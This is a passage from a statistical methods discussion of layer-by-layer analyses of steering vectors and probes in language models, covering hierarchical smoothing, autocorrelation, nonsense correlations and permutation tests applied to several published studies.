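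The method depends on a good estimate of τ. With 20 concepts, the estimated standard deviation lies between 0.73 and 1.26 times the true value in nine out of ten studies. With five, the estimate is much less stable and can be zero. The model then gives every concept the same curve.

Partial pooling also assumes that no concept is fundamentally different from the rest. In Llama 3.3 70B, the best layer found for a professional tone is layer 5, while for the other 19 concepts it is between 24 and 45. A model with normally distributed deviations would pull the curve for professional tone towards the others. But the early peak is probably real, because Gemma 2 2B also has its best result for this concept at an early layer, layer 2. One possible reason is that these models already sound professional without steering, so weak steering at an early layer does no harm and scores well.

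### Smoothness and relative depth

The analyst limits how flexible a curve can be by setting the number of bumps, and the software chooses the penalty within that limit. The fitted curve's effective degrees of freedom measure how much flexibility it uses. A straight line has 1, not counting its overall level. If this number is close to the limit for a fitted curve, the limit rather than the data may be determining the curve's shape, and the analyst should raise the limit and refit.

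Automatic methods for choosing the penalty usually assume independent residuals. If the residuals are correlated across nearby layers, these methods fit that correlation as signal and produce a curve that is too wavy, with a band that is too narrow. Including the autocorrelation in the model reduces the problem. It also helps to fit the curves with two or three fixed degrees of smoothness and report any conclusion that changes.

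Penalised curves smooth out sudden jumps. A steering effect that rises from zero to its maximum within two layers appears as a gradual rise, so the fitted average is a poor basis for naming an onset layer.

When models have different numbers of layers, analysts usually rescale depth to run from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. This assumes the same things happen at the same fraction of the depth in each model. The best layers reported by Robertson and colleagues give only mixed support for this assumption.

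| Model | Layers | Median best layer over 20 concepts | As a share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 16 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 30 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 31 | 0.39 |

The best layers of the two larger models agree more closely in layer number than in relative depth. However, three models are too few to establish a rule, and these best layers come from a noisy search. It is safer to use relative depth but give each model its own smooth deviation, just as each concept has one.

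A study with several models also has to avoid counting its concepts more than once. Robertson and colleagues find that concepts whose direction rotates more between questions have lower best scores, with a rank correlation of −0.46. They get a p-value of 0.0002 by treating the 60 combinations of concept and model as independent. But the same concepts tend to be context-dependent in all three models: the question share has rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.87 between models. If the 20 concepts were the only independent units, the same correlation of −0.46 would have a p-value of about 0.04.

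### Outcomes with floors and ceilings

Steering effects are often measured on bounded scales. Grades run from 0 to 100, and coherence grades cluster between 90 and 100. Billa's logit-lens accuracy for sums in Gemma-2-2B was exactly zero up to layer 19. A model with normal errors of constant size would give an uncertainty band that extends below zero at those layers, and would imply as much noise there as at layer 23.

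If the outcome is a count, such as the number of answers that changed, the analyst can model the log odds of a change, which are unbounded. For graded scores with many exact zeros, a two-part model works better. One part models the probability that steering has any effect at a layer, and the other models the size of any effect. Each part has its own smooth curve over depth.

When a model is fitted on the log-odds scale, the success rate of an average concept differs from the success rate averaged over all concepts. Suppose the log odds of success have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 2 across concepts. A concept with the mean log odds then succeeds 12% of the time, but the average success rate over all concepts is 22%, because a few highly steerable concepts raise it. A paper should state which rate its curve shows.

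### Checking the residuals

After fitting the model, the analyst arranges each scan's residuals in layer order and computes the correlation between neighbouring residuals, averaged over scans. If the true autocorrelation is zero, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.2 for one 26-layer scan but only 0.04 for 20 independent ones. Averaging doesn't remove the downward bias caused by fitting a separate deviation to every concept.

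A clearly positive correlation means that the concept curves are too smooth or that the model needs a correlated residual. A clearly negative one suggests that the curves overfit the noise. Residuals from different concepts at the same layer should also be unrelated. If they tend to be high together at layer 18, the average curve is too smooth there, or the concepts share test questions and the model has no term for them.

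### The average concept and the next one

A hierarchical model fitted to a set of scans can be used to estimate the average across concepts or to predict the result for one new concept, and the interval for the prediction is much wider. For C concepts with a standard deviation τ between them, the standard error of the average is τ/√C, and the standard deviation of the prediction is τ × √(1 + 1/C).

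The best scores in Llama 3.3 70B range from 59.9 for "evil" to 93.5 for a professional tone, with a mean of 78.0 and a standard deviation of 9.2. Treating the 20 concepts as a random sample gives a 95% interval of 74 to 82 for the average concept. For a new concept, the 95% prediction interval is 58 to 98. Adding 80 more concepts would shrink the interval for the average by more than half but would hardly change the prediction interval.

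The first interval supports a claim such as "steering works well on average in this model". A team that wants to steer towards a new concept needs the second interval. Both depend on how the researcher chose the concepts, and Robertson and colleagues selected theirs by hand from existing lists and earlier work. Their scores are also slightly too high, because the search chose each setting using the same 100 questions used to score it.

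The same distinction applies to whole curves. A band around f describes only the average profile, so a band for a new concept must add the variation in g_c. The average can also have a shape that no concept shares. If every concept has a narrow peak but the peaks fall anywhere from layer 24 to layer 45, the average is a broad, low hump. An analyst should therefore plot the individual curves along with the average, and model the peak's position directly if the claim is about that position.

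A whole-curve bootstrap over concepts gives a band for the average without assuming smoothness or normality. The hierarchical model is worth the extra assumptions when the analyst also wants better estimates for single concepts, a prediction for a new concept, or a way to combine scans that cover different layers.

### Two published models

Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, taught new nouns to two models that accept images and text. The models learned whether a noun was singular or plural either from pictures or from the grammar of example sentences. Studdiford and Misra then used three methods to intervene on the activations at every fifth layer and the last layer, to switch the model's preference between singular and plural verbs. They compared how well the interventions worked on nouns learned in the two ways.

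They fitted a mixed-effects regression with fixed effects for the kind of learning, the method, the model and the number of distracting nouns in the sentence, and a random intercept for each layer. The effect of learning from pictures was −0.068 on a log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.149 (p = 0.65) and a 95% interval from about −0.36 to 0.23. The typical intervention effect was 4.3 for the most effective method on the simplest sentences, so the data rule out a comparatively large difference but are still consistent with a small one.

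A random intercept for each layer treats layers as exchangeable, so it assumes that layers 15 and 20 are no more alike than layers 5 and 25. If layer 15 has a noisy low value between two high neighbours, the model pulls it towards the average of all layers, whereas a smooth curve would pull it towards its neighbours. For a skipped layer, the model predicts the overall average. It also uses the same intercept for layer 15 in the two language models, although that layer may be at a different relative depth in each.

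This does little harm to Studdiford and Misra's comparison, because they tested both kinds of noun at every layer, so the layer's own level cancels out. A bigger problem is that the main analysis uses one trained pair of nouns for each kind of learning. Testing that pair with more methods and layers adds rows to the regression but no new nouns, and the standard error does not include variation between training runs. They did repeat the analysis with four more pairs in the smaller model and found similar results, except with a fourth method that the regression leaves out. They could have included these repeats in the estimate by adding a random effect for each trained pair. The regression also assumes that the effect of learning from pictures is the same at every layer, so opposite effects at early and late layers could cancel.

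In *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026) do model the order of the layers. They studied whether language models store common phrases such as "pick up" as single units. At each layer, they trained a probe to recognise "up" as an ordinary preposition and applied it to "up" in verb phrases. A lower score means "up" looks less like the separate word. They measured probe scores rather than steering effects, but the statistical problem is the same, with phrases in place of concepts.

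They fitted a smooth surface over phrase frequency and layer, a second surface for how predictable "up" is after the verb, and a random intercept for each phrase. The frequency effect can therefore change gradually with depth. In their first experiment, the effect of predictability begins in earlier layers in the larger models than in the smaller ones.

The intercept shifts a phrase's curve by the same amount at every layer, so the curve cannot have its own shape. The model also has no term for autocorrelation. For OLMo-3 7B, a 32-layer model, the data contain 4,081 phrases with up to 20 sentences each, or as many as 2.6 million rows across all layers. Frequency is a property of the phrase, so the evidence about how its effect changes with depth comes from 4,081 units. If the scores of a phrase's sentences at one layer still correlate at 0.2 after the intercept is included, 20 sentences count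 as about four, and the standard error at that layer is too small by a factor of 2.2. Autocorrelation between neighbouring layers makes it smaller still.

The surface may also be too stiff. Houghton and colleagues appear to have used the software's default of five bumps in each direction, which allows at most 24 effective degrees of freedom. The fitted surfaces for OLMo-3 7B use nearly all of these (23.3 and 23.4). Five bumps over 32 layers are about eight layers apart, so the surface could not show a change that happens within three or four layers.

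Their separate analysis of the final layer avoids these problems, because each phrase has one intercept and there is only one layer. In OLMo-3 7B, an increase of one standard deviation in log frequency lowers the score by 1.00, with a 95% interval from 0.88 to 1.11. The analysis also includes frequency and predictability together, while the surfaces model them separately, although the two correlate at 0.34. The claim that common phrases differ in the final layer is therefore better supported than any claim about the layer where the difference begins.

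| Part of the full model | Studdiford and Misra | Houghton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average curve over depth | separate shift for each layer, in no order | smooth surface |
| Deviation of each unit | none for the trained nouns | one constant per phrase |
| Variation between training runs | outside the model, four repeats | none |
| Correlated residual | none | none |

### After choosing a layer and a configuration

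Many scans end with one chosen layer, and the paper then reports how well steering works there. Repeating only the final run shows how stable the result is at the layer already chosen. In *Topological Steering*, Guérand and Nguyen (2026) built a vector that separates harmful from harmless requests, using clusters of activations instead of the usual difference of means. They measured the distance between the two groups along the vector, divided by a standard deviation. The gain is the increase in this measure over the usual method.

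For the selected configuration, at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, five seeds gave gains of 0.00819, 0.00772, 0.00752, 0.01271 and 0.00997. The mean is 0.00922 and the standard deviation is 0.00218, so the standard error is 0.00218/√5 ≈ 0.00097. The t-based 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 0.0065 to 0.0119. The prediction interval for a single new seed is wider, from 0.003 to 0.016. The "best" gain in the main results, 0.0127, is the highest of the five.

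This interval is conditional on the configuration. Before the five runs, Guérand and Nguyen had searched random combinations of settings, including layers 8 to 20, and refined the best ones. They then tested the leading candidates on these five seeds and discarded any whose mean gain was too low. The seeds were new at that point, so any luck with seeds during the search doesn't carry over into the interval. But they would not have reported a candidate that had five unlucky seeds. The data split also stayed fixed throughout, so a configuration that happened to suit the held-out requests would keep that advantage in every run.

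The final choice among the remaining candidates used the same graders as the main behavioural result. One grader judged 51% of answers to 104 harmful requests unsafe without steering and 69% with it, an increase of 19 answers. Part of that increase comes from choosing the candidate that scored highest with these graders.

Another of their experiments suggests that the choice of configuration matters a good deal. In a separate layer sweep of six models, the best layer for the same Llama model was 16, and the gain there was only 0.001. Gains were between 0.001 and 0.018 for five of the models but 0.750 for Gemma 2 9B. They differ this much partly because the score cannot exceed 2 when the two groups are equally large, since Guérand and Nguyen compute the standard deviation over both groups together. The usual method already scored 1.95 to 1.98 in the five models with small gains, but 0.50 in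 Gemma. An average gain over models would therefore mean very little.

To measure the uncertainty of the whole procedure, a researcher would redraw the requests and repeat every step, from the search over layers to the final choice. Each repetition needs a set of test requests that played no part in the search. The variance of the resulting gains has two parts:

Var(gain) = average variance within a configuration + variance between the configurations chosen.

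Five seeds of one configuration estimate only the first part. Suppose repeated searches chose configurations whose true gains had a standard deviation of 0.003. A single result would then have a standard deviation of √(0.00218² + 0.003²) ≈ 0.0037. Five complete repetitions would typically give an interval of ± 0.0046 around their mean, compared with ± 0.0027 for the five seeds. The mean would probably also be lower, because the test requests would no longer give the winning configuration an advantage.

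The complete procedure took Guérand and Nguyen about 3.3 hours on one graphics processor, so five repetitions would take about 17 hours and yield five chosen layers. If these were 14, 15, 15, 16 and 15, the researcher could recommend a narrow range. If they were spread from 8 to 20 with similar gains, a specific layer would not be worth reporting, but the procedure for choosing it could still be useful.

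## Rank correlation between two profiles: three methods on one published result

Two profiles can have a high rank correlation over layers just because both are autocorrelated and rise with depth. Billa's study of steering vectors reports one result with enough numbers to compare three approaches to this problem: effective numbers of layers, permutation, and a hierarchical summary over concepts.

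### Logit-lens accuracy against steering effect

Billa starts from a plausible mechanism. Adding a vector to the residual stream at a late layer changes the output by roughly that vector multiplied by the model's output matrix. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the activations, so steering towards an answer should work best at layers where the logit lens already yields correct answers.

To test this, Billa measured both quantities at all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B for five families of 348 to 831 prompts each. In each family, the steering vector points towards one target answer. The steering effect is the average rise in that answer's probability on prompts with other answers.

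| Family | Target answer | Prompts with that answer | First layer with accuracy above 10% | Rank correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word changes | thin | 4 | 18 | 0.871 | 0.809 |
| Analogies | dark | 3 | 17 | 0.866 | 0.647 |
| Sequences | November | 10 | 19 | 0.814 | 0.869 |
| Geography | Spanish | 56 | 22 | 0.758 | 0.372 |
| Arithmetic | 9 | 74 | 21 | 0.719 | 0.688 |

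Pooling all 130 combinations of layer and family gives a rank correlation of 0.777. The pattern also appears in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, where the correlations for arithmetic, geography and sequences are between 0.66 and 0.93.

The two highest correlations on Gemma come from very few prompts. The vector for analogies is the average of three prompts minus the average of 345. The same three prompts define the vector at every layer, so an odd prompt could distort the whole steering curve, and measuring more layers would not help. In the three larger models, Billa left out families with fewer than ten target prompts. That rule would have excluded both word changes and analogies on Gemma. The two families are also closely related, since both ask about opposites such as hot and cold.

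### Ties at zero

Logit-lens accuracy for arithmetic is exactly zero at layers 0 to 19, so 20 of the 26 layers tie. Spearman's method gives tied layers their average rank, which limits how high the correlation can go. If t of n layers tie in one profile and the other profile has no ties, the maximum is

ρ(max) = √(1 − (t³ − t)/(n³ − n)).

For n = 26 and t = 20, this is 0.74. The reported 0.719 is therefore almost as high as it could be.

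The same applies to other families. Accuracy is zero at layers 0 to 15 in all five, so no family's correlation could exceed 0.876, and the correlation for word changes is 0.871. For sequences, accuracy stays at zero until layer 18, so the maximum is about 0.82, and the reported correlation is 0.814. The differences between the families' correlations may therefore depend mainly on how early accuracy rises above zero, and little on how well accuracy predicts steering.

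A correlation near its maximum also doesn't show that accuracy can identify the best layer. If the six layers with non-zero arithmetic accuracy are also the six where steering works best, the correlation is between 0.71 and 0.74, depending on the order of those six. A random order gives 0.72 on average, and Billa found 0.719. This result is therefore good evidence that steering works better at late layers than at early ones, but almost no evidence about which late layer to choose.

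### The paper's checks for depth

Billa reports three checks on whether the shared rise with depth explains these correlations. One check shuffles the steering effects among the layers of each family. In 10,000 shuffles, the pooled correlation never reached 0.777. Billa points out that shuffling destroys the autocorrelation within each family.

This kind of test can fail completely. The statistician Udny Yule described "nonsense correlations" between unrelated time series in 1926. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (Zhu and Xie, 2026) proves that when an ordinary shuffle test uses distance correlation to compare two independent running totals of random steps, the probability of a false positive approaches 100% as the series get longer.

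Collecting more points doesn't help, because the ordinary correlation between two long random walks has a standard deviation of about 0.49 however long they are. In Zhu and Xie's simulations, distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.51 for walks of 50 steps and 0.50 for walks of 5,000. As the walks lengthened, the distance correlation between their individual steps fell from 0.24 to 0.03. Each value in a running total includes every earlier step, so new points largely repeat old ones. The residual stream is also a running total, although a profile measured on it need not behave like a random walk.

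Another check uses a partial correlation. Billa fits a straight line through each profile against layer number, subtracts it, and correlates what remains. This gives 0.507 for the pooled data and between 0.372 and 0.869 for the separate families. (These are Pearson correlations, which use the values themselves, so readers can't compare them directly with the rank correlations.)

Subtracting a straight line is not enough if both curves are flat at first and then rise steeply. For example, one artificial curve is zero up to layer 19 and then rises linearly, and another starts the same rise two layers earlier. The curves have only a late rise in common, but their correlation is 0.97, and it is still 0.96 after controlling for layer number.

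The accuracies reported for arithmetic have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.84 both before and after subtracting the best-fitting straight line. This contradicts Billa's claim that the partial correlation "addresses the autocorrelation concern directly". The p-values for the partial correlations are still calculated as if the layers were independent. For geography, using 23 degrees of freedom, the number for 26 independent layers, gives the reported p = 0.067.

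In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, Harris (2020) simulated ten neurons whose activity drifted slowly over 200 trials, along with an animal's behaviour that was unrelated to them. A standard regression test found a significant relationship in all 1,000 simulations. Harris then predicted each value from the one before it and tested only the prediction errors, but the test still gave too many false positives because the drift was more complex than this correction assumes.

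Billa's remaining check keeps only the combinations of layer and family with non-zero accuracy. Among these, accuracy still correlates positively with the steering effect, while depth alone does not separate effective layers from ineffective ones. This check comes closest to answering the right question because it removes the long run of zeros. Billa doesn't report the size of either correlation.

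A more flexible control is to subtract a separate average for each layer, which removes any depth trend that all concepts share, whatever its shape. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) does this for 38 datasets and six models. Its main predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the variance of the activations around their group averages. This ratio's correlation with steering success ranges from 0.69 to 0.82 across the six models, and from 0.64 to 0.79 after the subtraction. For another predictor, an estimate of how many dimensions the activation differences occupy, the correlation falls to 0.07 over all models. The control can therefore help distinguish predictors that only follow depth from those that predict steering success beyond the shared depth trend.

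Bhattarai and Alhanai count each combination of dataset and layer as one observation when they compute the correlations. For the smaller Qwen 3 model, they report a correlation of 0.81 with a 95% interval from 0.78 to 0.83. Counting all the layers of a dataset as one observation would widen the interval to about 0.66 to 0.90. Both intervals exclude zero, but the reported one is probably too narrow for a claim about new datasets.

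The same control would leave Billa little usable data, because accuracy is identical in all five families at layers 0 to 15. Only the last ten layers could contribute, with five values each.

### Effective numbers and blocks

The simplest correction replaces the 26 layers with an effective number that depends on the autocorrelation of both profiles. If both have an autocorrelation of 0.8, the 26 layers count as about 5.7 independent layers. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026), a study of turn-by-turn measurements in chatbot conversations, also sets the t-test's degrees of freedom to the effective number minus two.

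| Family | Rank correlation | p with 26 independent layers | p with 5.7 effective layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word changes | 0.871 | below 0.000001 | 0.03 |
| Analogies | 0.866 | below 0.000001 | 0.03 |
| Sequences | 0.814 | below 0.000001 | 0.06 |
| Geography | 0.758 | 0.00001 | 0.09 |
| Arithmetic | 0.719 | 0.00004 | 0.12 |

The autocorrelation of 0.8 is an assumption, but the 0.84 for arithmetic accuracy suggests that it is not extreme. If both autocorrelations were 0.84, the 26 layers would count as 4.4 independent layers, and the p-value for sequences would rise to about 0.14.

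The correction assumes that both profiles are stationary. As Harris explains, stationarity is a property of all the curves that an experiment could produce, so one curve is not enough to check it. A process is not stationary if every repeat shows the same trend from beginning to end. Here the five families act as repeats. In every one, accuracy is zero at layers 0 to 15 and rises sharply between layers 17 and 22, so accuracy clearly depends on the layer's position.

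For such a curve, an autocorrelation of 0.84 comes almost entirely from one long flat stretch and one rise, not from random drift that could have gone up or down at any depth. The p-value of 0.06 is therefore no more trustworthy than the one below 0.000001. The 0.06 shows how much the textbook value depends on assuming that the layers are independent, but it is not a corrected value to report.

All five families come from one network and rise over the same layers, so pooling them doesn't average out their trends. Pooling makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the part that depth alone explains. The pooled partial correlation of 0.507 would have a p-value of about 0.006 if pooling gave five times as many effective layers, about 28.

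The block bootstrap, which here draws the same blocks of layers from both profiles, works no better. With blocks of five layers, the arithmetic curve has 22 possible blocks, and 16 of them contain only zeros. Nearly one in five redrawn arithmetic profiles would have zero accuracy at all 26 layers, making the correlation undefined. Subtracting a trend before drawing the blocks would avoid this, but the rise is most of what the two curves have in common, and the analyst would have to decide how much of it to count as trend.

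### Exchanging whole curves between families

A permutation test can avoid assumptions about the shape of the curves by leaving every curve intact and changing only which ones go together. For the five families, it works as follows:

1. Correlate each family's accuracy curve with its own steering curve and average the five results. The average is 0.81.
2. Give each family a steering curve from the same set of five, in a new order, and compute the average again.
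3. Do this for all 120 possible orders, including the original. The p-value is the share of orders with an average at least as high as the original one.

Under the null hypothesis, the accuracy curve for geography matches the steering curve for geography no better than it matches the one for arithmetic. Re-pairing preserves each curve's zeros, late rise and autocorrelation, so a shared depth trend raises the correlation for all 120 orders alike, and only a link specific to the family can give the original order an unusually high correlation.

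Neuroscientists use the same test with recording sessions in place of families. Harris calls it session permutation and found that it gave the right rate of false positives in simulations where most alternatives failed. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) compared simulated neurons with the estimated values of an animal's choices in other sessions, and found that a neuron's t-value had to exceed a threshold substantially higher than the usual 2 to be significant at the 5% level.

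With five families, the smallest possible p-value is 1/120 ≈ 0.008, reached only if the original order beats all 119 others. That would be low enough for a single test. The test requires accuracy and steering curves for all five families, but Billa reports per-layer accuracies for arithmetic only.

Even with all the curves, the average rank correlation would be a poor test statistic. The arithmetic accuracy curve has a correlation between 0.71 and 0.74 with any steering curve that is highest at the last six layers. If the other families' steering curves also have that shape, re-pairing the curves across families could change the average by only a few hundredths, whether or not accuracy predicts steering within a family. Restricting the test to layers 16 to 25 would remove the zeros that all families share and could make the correct pairing easier to distinguish.

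The families should also be interchangeable under the null hypothesis. A steering curve built from three target prompts is probably noisier than one built from 74, so the five core families may not meet this condition. Billa also built 25 families with two possible answers each, such as "hot" or "cold", using the same number of templates and roughly 88 prompts per answer in most of them. These would suit the test much better. Steering results exist for 24 of them, enough that the smallest possible p-value would no longer be a limit.

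Twenty-four families would be enough to test even a single family, by comparing its own pairing with the 23 mismatched ones. The smallest possible p-value would be 1/24 ≈ 0.042. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* describes the same comparison for repeated experiments and calls a single pair of series an "n-of-one problem". It likens testing such a pair to judging from one patient whether diabetes and vision loss are related.

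### Families as the sample

A hierarchical analysis also uses families as its units. Fitting the full model requires all the curves. With only the summary numbers, the analyst can treat the five correlations as a sample, convert each to arctanh(ρ), compute a t-based interval and convert its endpoints back to correlations.

| Measure | Average | 95% interval for the average | 95% prediction interval for a new family |
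|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.81 | 0.72 to 0.88 | 0.50 to 0.94 |
| Partial correlation | 0.71 | 0.42 to 0.87 | −0.20 to 0.96 |

None of these intervals requires an estimate of the autocorrelation, because autocorrelation makes each family's correlation less reliable and so widens the spread between families. The intervals do assume that the five families are a random sample of concepts, which is optimistic because two of them are about opposites. With only the three families that have at least ten target prompts, the average partial correlation is still 0.69, but its interval runs from −0.30 to 0.97.

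Both intervals for the average exclude zero when all five families are included. But zero is the wrong benchmark, because curves that rise with depth correlate positively even if they come from different families. Adding more families would narrow the interval around this positive value and make the evidence against zero look stronger, but it wouldn't show that accuracy predicts steering for any particular concept.

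A better quantity is, for each family, the correlation between its accuracy curve and its own steering curve, minus the average correlation between the same accuracy curve and the other four steering curves. If the profiles share only a dependence on depth, this difference should be zero on average. A hierarchical model of these differences would estimate how much concept-specific information the accuracy profile adds.

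| Method | What counts as an observation | Result | Main weakness here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook formula | 26 layers | p below 0.000001 for sequences | layers are not independent |
| Effective number | about 5.7 layers | p ≈ 0.06 for sequences | profiles are not stationary |
| Exchanging curves | 5 families | p of 0.008 at best | needs the unpublished curves |
| Hierarchical summary | 5 families | average of 0.81 (0.72 to 0.88) | zero is the wrong benchmark |

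### How well depth alone predicts steering

Billa's other results give some idea of a fairer benchmark. Billa also measured perturbation sensitivity at each layer, which is how strongly the rest of the network amplifies a small random change to the activations. Its correlation with the steering effect ranges from −0.73 to −0.99 across the five families. In three of them, including arithmetic, this correlation is stronger than the one between logit-lens accuracy and the steering effect.

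A random change contains no information about "November" or "Spanish". For arithmetic, sensitivity falls steadily from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24, then rises to 1,469 at the last layer. Sensitivity may well affect how steering works, but its high correlations show that a predictor can rank the layers well without any information about the concept.

A more practical comparison is between ways of choosing a steering layer. Always steering Gemma-2-2B at layer 24, the second-to-last layer, gives 100% of the best possible effect for sequences and analogies, 99.6% for word changes, 92% for arithmetic and 79% for geography. Choosing the layer with the highest logit-lens accuracy, excluding the last layer, gives at least 99.6% in every family. Choosing by accuracy therefore improves on the fixed rule in only two of the five families, arithmetic and geography.

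The result for geography depends on excluding the last layer. Logit-lens accuracy for geography is highest at layer 25, the last layer, where steering achieves 0.1% of the best possible effect. If that layer is excluded, steering at the remaining layer with the highest accuracy achieves 100%. Billa reports both results and treats the last layer as anomalous. The anomaly may occur because the logit lens rescales intermediate activations in a way suited only to the final ones. A trained version of the lens, which corrects for this mismatch, removes the anomaly in Qwen and Pythia models but not in Gemma.

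Excluding the last layer is reasonable, but the researcher should decide to do so before seeing the steering results, because the exclusion also affects other models. Accuracy is highest at the last layer for two of the five families in Llama 3.1 8B and for three in Mistral-7B. A fair test would apply the rule to new concepts in all the models and compare it with always steering at the second-to-last layer.

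### From layers to concepts

Billa also claims that logit-lens accuracy predicts which concepts a researcher can steer at all. For each two-answer concept family, Billa compared the highest accuracy at any layer with the largest steering effect. On Gemma-2-2B, the rank correlation between the two across 24 families is 0.86. Each family contributes one point, so autocorrelation between layers and the shared rise with depth no longer inflate the sample size.

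*An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* describes an approximate interval that works well for rank correlations:

arctanh(ρ) ± 1.96 × √((1 + ρ²/2)/(n − 3)),

converted back to the correlation scale. For 0.86 and 24 concepts, it runs from 0.66 to 0.95. This is much stronger evidence than any of the correlations across layers. It does follow a less successful attempt: across the original, less uniform families, the correlation was only 0.18, which Billa attributes to differences in the number of answers, the size of the groups and the format of the prompts.

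Much of the 0.86 correlation comes from concepts that hardly respond to steering. In 12 of the 24 concepts, accuracy does not exceed 0.074 at any layer, and steering raises the target's probability by at most 0.024. If the other 12 concepts all had larger effects, but accuracy were unrelated to effect size within each half, the correlation would still be 0.75.

Billa therefore repeats the analysis for concepts with a peak accuracy above 0.1. On Gemma, the correlation across the remaining 12 falls to 0.52, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.85. One of the large exceptions is the concept of even and odd numbers, which has a peak accuracy of 0.265 but a steering effect of only 0.006, because its steering vector barely points towards the word "odd". Leaving it out raises the correlation to 0.61.

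| Model | Concepts with peak accuracy above 0.1 | Rank correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 9 | 0.50 | −0.29 to 0.88 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 0.52 | −0.12 to 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 | 0.93 | 0.65 to 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.86 | 0.51 to 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 0.84 | 0.49 to 0.96 |

The correlations for the two largest models are clearly positive, so accuracy does seem to rank concepts by how steerable they are in those models. The smallest model in the table has the highest correlation, which doesn't fit Billa's suggestion that the prediction improves with model size. The intervals also overlap widely. If the estimates were independent, the gap between Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B would be about 1.4 standard errors.

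All five models were tested on nearly the same list of concepts, so they are not independent tests of the claim. Accuracy in Gemma-2-2B predicts steering effects in Llama 3.1 8B with a correlation of 0.88, about as well as Llama's own accuracy does. This is useful for screening concepts on a small model. It also suggests that the correlation reflects stable differences between these concepts, such as how directly the prompts lead to a one-word answer, so testing more models on the same list would add little. Seventeen concepts above the 0.1 threshold would be enough for the interval on Gemma to exclude zero if the correlation stayed at 0.52.
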